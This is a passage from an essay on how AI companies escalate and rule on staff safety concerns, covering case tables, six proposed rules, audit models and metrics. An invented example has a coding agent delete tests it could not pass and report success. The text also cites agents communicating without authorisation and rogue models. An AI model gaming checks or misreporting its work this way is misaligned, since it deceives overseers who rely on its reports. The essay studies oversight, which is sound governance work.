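| Tumbler Ridge | Reviewers or investigators | Disputed | Disputed | A credible and imminent threat |
| SB 53 | Certain safety staff | Company channel to directors, or the state | None named | Only what the company's own framework sets |
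| OpenAI's procedure | Anyone working for OpenAI | Managers or Compliance, then possibly leadership or the board committee | For releases, the chief executive or a delegate | Set only for the most severe risks |
| Pauses in 2026 | Tests and monitors; staff role unknown | OpenAI's alerts go to three teams; otherwise unknown | Unknown | At OpenAI, Critical capability or a breach nobody can rule out |
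| Dismissed researchers | Three safety researchers | Unknown for any specific warning | Unknown | Unknown |

| Case | Deadline | Default | Outcome | Reply | Where it stopped or succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | The launch next morning | Launch | Loss of the crew | Engineers heard their managers' decision | Stopped at step 3, passing it on |
| Hospital emergency teams | The team comes when called | Ordinary care continues | Many more calls, no clear fall in deaths | Usually at the bedside | Often stopped at step 2, speaking |
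| GPT-4o update | Launch day | Launch | Release, then withdrawal within days | Unknown | Stopped at step 5, judging it |
| Tumbler Ridge | Unknown | No report to police | A ban but no report | Unknown | Stopped at step 5 or 6, depending on whose account is right |
| SB 53 | None for a ruling | Work continues | Unknown | Monthly status updates | Reaches directors, who need not rule on it |
| OpenAI's procedure | None for safety concerns | Work continues | Unknown | Notice that the review has ended | Unknown |
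| Pauses in 2026 | 30 minutes for OpenAI's alerts | For those alerts, work stops | Several pauses and a withheld release | Unknown | Succeeded at step 6, acting |
| Dismissed researchers | Unknown | Unknown | Dismissal, for disputed reasons | Unknown | Unknown |

The Challenger row is complete because a public inquiry took testimony from the people involved. The rows for the AI companies are most often missing who decided and what the employee heard back.

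### Patterns, and the cases that fit them worst

Staff voiced doubts before the Challenger launch and the GPT-4o update, and the process failed after they spoke up. OpenAI staff also discussed calling the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar before the company decided against it. Hospitals fit this pattern least, since nurses often did not call for help at all. The difference may come partly from how people find such cases. Inquiries, lawsuits and newspapers start from a disaster and look for earlier warnings, and unvoiced doubts leave no emails to find. MERIT's investigators started from the patients in danger, so they could also count the times when nobody called. Silence may be just as common at AI companies but missing from the public record.

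The people asked to stop work often stood to lose something if they did. Marshall's managers faced a delay to their own programme, and the GPT-4o team faced losing a version that users liked. In *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, an opinion piece in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that offers no data, Adobe's head of AI governance likewise argues that at most large companies, the power to stop a model belongs to someone whose main job is shipping products. Tumbler Ridge does not fit this pattern, because a report to the police would not have delayed any product. The pauses of 2026 also show that executives sometimes stop work even when doing so hurts their own interests. A conflict of interest probably makes a bad refusal more likely, but removing the conflict would not prevent every bad refusal.

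Measured triggers seem to produce faster action than human judgements. OpenAI announced restrictions on Astra the day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical capability. By contrast, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI engineers saw some of its agents' unauthorised communication in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. The paper says every company should measure this kind of delay.

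The hospitals are again an exception, because they had numerical limits, yet staff often did not call when a patient crossed one. A measurement brings quick action only if somebody has to respond to it, or if work stops when nobody does. In September, OpenAI proposed a rule of the second kind, that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Under this rule, somebody could still acknowledge the alert and do nothing else.

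Written thresholds settled some hard cases in advance, well for Astra and badly for Tumbler Ridge. They settled much less after the break-in at Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that outside experts thought the models might already have crossed a line at which OpenAI's own policy required pausing their development. A threshold has no effect until someone rules that a model has crossed it, and people can disagree about that ruling as much as about the decision the threshold was meant to replace.

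Companies can also loosen a threshold before any model reaches it. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's safety framework. The earlier version gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" AI research, but the later one dropped the number and referred only to historical rates. The company may still use a precise figure internally, but an employee arguing that a model had crossed the threshold would have less to cite.

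### A minimal structure

Six rules would repair most of the failures in the tables:

1. A named decision owner outside the product line rules on each concern that asks for a launch to change.
2. The owner has 24 hours.
3. The launch waits until the owner has ruled, and until any appeal is over.
4. An owner who refuses gives a written reason that addresses the evidence.
5. The employee can appeal once, to a named person who does not report to the owner and who also has 24 hours.
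6. The employee receives each decision and the reason for it.

Under these rules, Roger Boisjoly could have filed his objection himself, so Thiokol's managers could not have withdrawn it. The objection would have gone to somebody outside the booster project and could have reached Aldrich or Moore on appeal. They might still have approved the launch, but they would have known the engineers opposed it.

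The rules would have helped less in the Tumbler Ridge case. A decision owner applying the old threshold could have refused within the hour and written, perhaps correctly, that no attack was imminent. A good procedure does not correct a bad threshold, so companies have to review their thresholds separately.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay about an early version of that document, goes further and proposes a veto for each of four groups, all of which would have to sign off on any risky deployment. It argues that such a rule would have prevented the Challenger launch, where engineers could advise but not veto. This is doubtful, because the contractor, Thiokol, already had something close to a veto when George Hardy refused to launch against its advice. Thiokol's managers, who had a customer to please, gave up that veto, and the engineers could not use it without them.

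OpenAI's September guidelines also favour vetoes. 凤凰网 lists the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist as possible reviewers of a training run, each able to block it. If each of three reviewers independently misses a real danger half the time and blocks a sound run 10 percent of the time, together they miss only 12.5 percent of dangers (0.5³) but block 27 percent of sound runs (1 − 0.9³). Reviewers under the same deadline will tend to miss the same dangers, so the extra vetoes will add much less protection.

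### One concern, hour by hour

In this invented example, a company plans to release a coding agent at 9 a.m. on Thursday. An engineer notices that in 3 of 40 trial tasks, the agent deleted a software test it could not pass and then reported success.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | The engineer files half a page describing what she saw and asks the company to hold the launch until it knows how often this happens. |
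| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | The decision owner promises a ruling by 9 a.m. on Wednesday and tells the launch team to wait for it. |
| Tuesday, 11 a.m. | The owner asks the product lead for a response and orders 200 runs each of the new agent and the current one. |
| Wednesday, 8 a.m. | The results arrive. The new agent deleted tests in four runs and the current one in three. |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | The owner refuses to hold the launch and writes that the new agent seems no worse than the one customers already use. |
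| Wednesday, 11 a.m. | The engineer appeals. Her three cases all came from tasks lasting over two hours, and none of the new runs lasted more than 40 minutes. |
| Wednesday, noon | The board committee member on call takes the appeal and, with a technical adviser, orders 60 long runs of each agent. |
| Thursday, 7 a.m. | The new agent deleted tests in nine long runs and the current one in one. |
| Thursday, 8 a.m. | The committee member reverses the ruling. The company may launch on time, but only with long tasks switched off. |
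| Thursday, 8:30 a.m. | The engineer, the owner and the product lead receive the decision and the reasons. |

The owner's refusal was reasonable given the first results, and the engineer could correct it because she could see what it was based on. The second result is fairly strong evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 60 such comparisons.

If the long runs had shown no difference, the company would have lost some computing time and a few people's attention for part of a day. A concern filed on Wednesday evening would have delayed the launch, probably by less than a day, or by about two days if someone appealed.

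This example is easy in one respect, because a night of testing could answer the question. Harder questions, such as whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, can't be settled overnight. The owner would still have to rule on them within 24 hours, but could hold the launch, restrict it, or let it go ahead while acknowledging in writing that the question was open.

### What the literature proposes

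Much of the writing on how AI companies should organise themselves borrows from banking. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts a model that divides responsibility for risk among three groups. Research and product teams, the first line, manage the risks of what they build. Risk, legal and compliance teams, the second line, advise and challenge them. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of both for the board.

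The model includes an escalation path that bypasses the product team. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that the second line report to the board or its risk committee, while the research team reports to the chief executive. However, the model does not give the decision to anyone outside the product line. In Schuett's version, the executives in charge of research or products keep ultimate responsibility for managing risk. A critic whom Schuett quotes warns that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

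The three lines of defence model is very common. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75 percent of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, so its popularity is weak evidence that it would reduce risk at an AI company.

Internal audit has slightly better evidence behind it. Schuett cites a survey of 37 chief audit executives in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. The sample was small, and the survey measured only perceptions. In a later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett proposes that auditors also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer whose research lead had threatened to fire them could go to the auditors, who could take the matter to the board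 without any secrets leaving the company. Schuett also warns that managers can capture an audit team informally, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

Auditors could check whether the six rules work in practice. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of models, technical systems and governance. Governance audits, which cover escalation, release gates and overrides, are the cheapest and disrupt launches least. They also stay valid longest, because reporting lines change more slowly than models do. But auditors are poorly placed to judge urgent concerns. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would review roughly three past launches at once. OpenAI scored zero for internal audit in Stelling and colleagues' comparison.

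Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor who works inside each laboratory but is paid from a fund to which all participating laboratories contribute. The supervisor would be an outside decision owner who could halt any action on a short published list, such as releasing a model above a stated capability. The proposed escalation path includes a time limit at every step. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting the idea. They acknowledge that theory does not prove it would work. The proposal also needs a contract that no laboratory is known to have signed.

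| Proposal | What it supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines of defence | A path around the product team | An independent decision owner, a deadline and a default |
| Internal audit | A second route to the board, and a check on whether the rules work | A ruling on an urgent concern |
| Embedded evaluators | A possible outside appeal | Authority to stop anything |
| A supervisor with stop powers | An outside decision owner, time limits and an appeal | Why a company would agree to it |
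| Vetoes for several executives | A default of stopping when reviewers disagree | Independence from the launch, and a reply to staff |

Charnock and colleagues concede that an outside appeal may be hard to establish for embedded evaluators while the arrangement is voluntary. They want individual evaluators to be able to report serious risks to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer.

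Some companies already have parts of such a structure. Anthropic's framework lets staff report breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Stelling and colleagues note that the company has committed to sending reports about that officer's conduct to board members. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had given OpenAI feedback on the previous version, so it was partly judging the response to its own advice.

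### Objections

Alarm fatigue leads people to stop responding to alarms that are usually false, as some hospital staff did with scores that patients with lung disease constantly triggered. A decision owner who receives too many weak concerns may likewise start refusing them unread. The number of open concerns equals the number arriving each day multiplied by the days each one takes. If four arrive a day, the owner has about four open when rulings take a day and 20 when they take five. Companies can limit this backlog by combining duplicates and letting the owner refuse an obviously weak concern in two sentences. Demanding more evidence from staff would also reduce the backlog, but the company would lose early warnings.

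Suppose that ten concerns arrive at random times in the 30 days before a launch, and each ruling takes a day. About 29 percent of launches would slip (1 − (29/30)¹⁰), by a day at most if nobody appealed. The real share would be higher, because testing often finishes just before a launch and concerns would cluster then. The structure would therefore cause some delay, but much less than a fixed waiting period for every model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar distinction about the company's August pause. Axios reported that she argued pacing means giving laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay.

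An executive who must sign every refusal may choose whatever is easiest to defend later. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. They would judge a decision by its process instead of its result, asking whether its owner disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered the warning. Courts and newspapers may still judge it by the result, and California's lawsuit gives OpenAI's lawyers an obvious reason to want fewer doubts in writing. This is probably the most serious of the four objections. Short records would help, because one page about the evidence leaves less room for legal padding than a ten-page form.

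The six rules preserve leaders' right to disagree with staff. Executives have to weigh risks that a tester never sees, including the risks of delay, and many concerns are wrong. An owner can refuse every concern, as long as each refusal has a reason and survives an appeal. Michael Griffin overruled two senior officials in much this way before STS-121. Allowing only one appeal also protects leaders, because staff cannot keep reopening a decision.

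### Measuring whether it works

Companies could publish three figures without revealing anything about their models. Each can mislead.

An owner can keep the average time to decision low by quickly refusing every concern. The average also excludes undecided concerns. If eight of ten concerns get a ruling in one day and the other two have waited 60 days, the average is still one day. A company should also report the age of its open concerns and the share of rulings made before the relevant launch.

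The recorded share of concerns that reach a decision owner depends on what the company counts as a concern. If managers log only the concerns they pass on, the share will be 100 percent, however many they leave out. An auditor could ask a random sample of staff, in confidence, whether they had raised a concern in the past six months, then check how many of those concerns appear in the log.

**The share of refusals reversed on appeal** is the hardest to interpret because it depends on which refusals employees appeal. Suppose two companies each refuse 100 concerns, 20 of them wrongly. At the first, employees appeal all 20 wrong refusals and ten correct ones, and the company reverses 18 of the wrong ones, a reversal rate of 60 percent. At the second, staff have little faith in appeals, so they appeal only four of the wrong refusals, along with 36 correct ones. The company reverses all four wrong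 ones, a rate of 10 percent. The second company looks better but leaves 16 wrong refusals in place, compared with two at the first.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a better measure of control than the number of stops, since frequent stops can result from either vigilant supervision or poor work earlier on. An owner could inflate their measure by granting trivial changes, such as an extra sentence in a model's documentation, so someone independent would have to review a sample of the changes.

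A drill would avoid some of these problems. Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA the highest score for escalation partly because it commits to regular safety drills. An auditor could file a realistic test concern a few times a year, without warning the decision owner, and record when it arrived, who ruled on it and whether the reply made sense. The auditor would know exactly how many test concerns had been raised, which no company can know about real ones. But drills cannot measure whether staff dare to speak up, because the auditor risks nothing by filing a concern.
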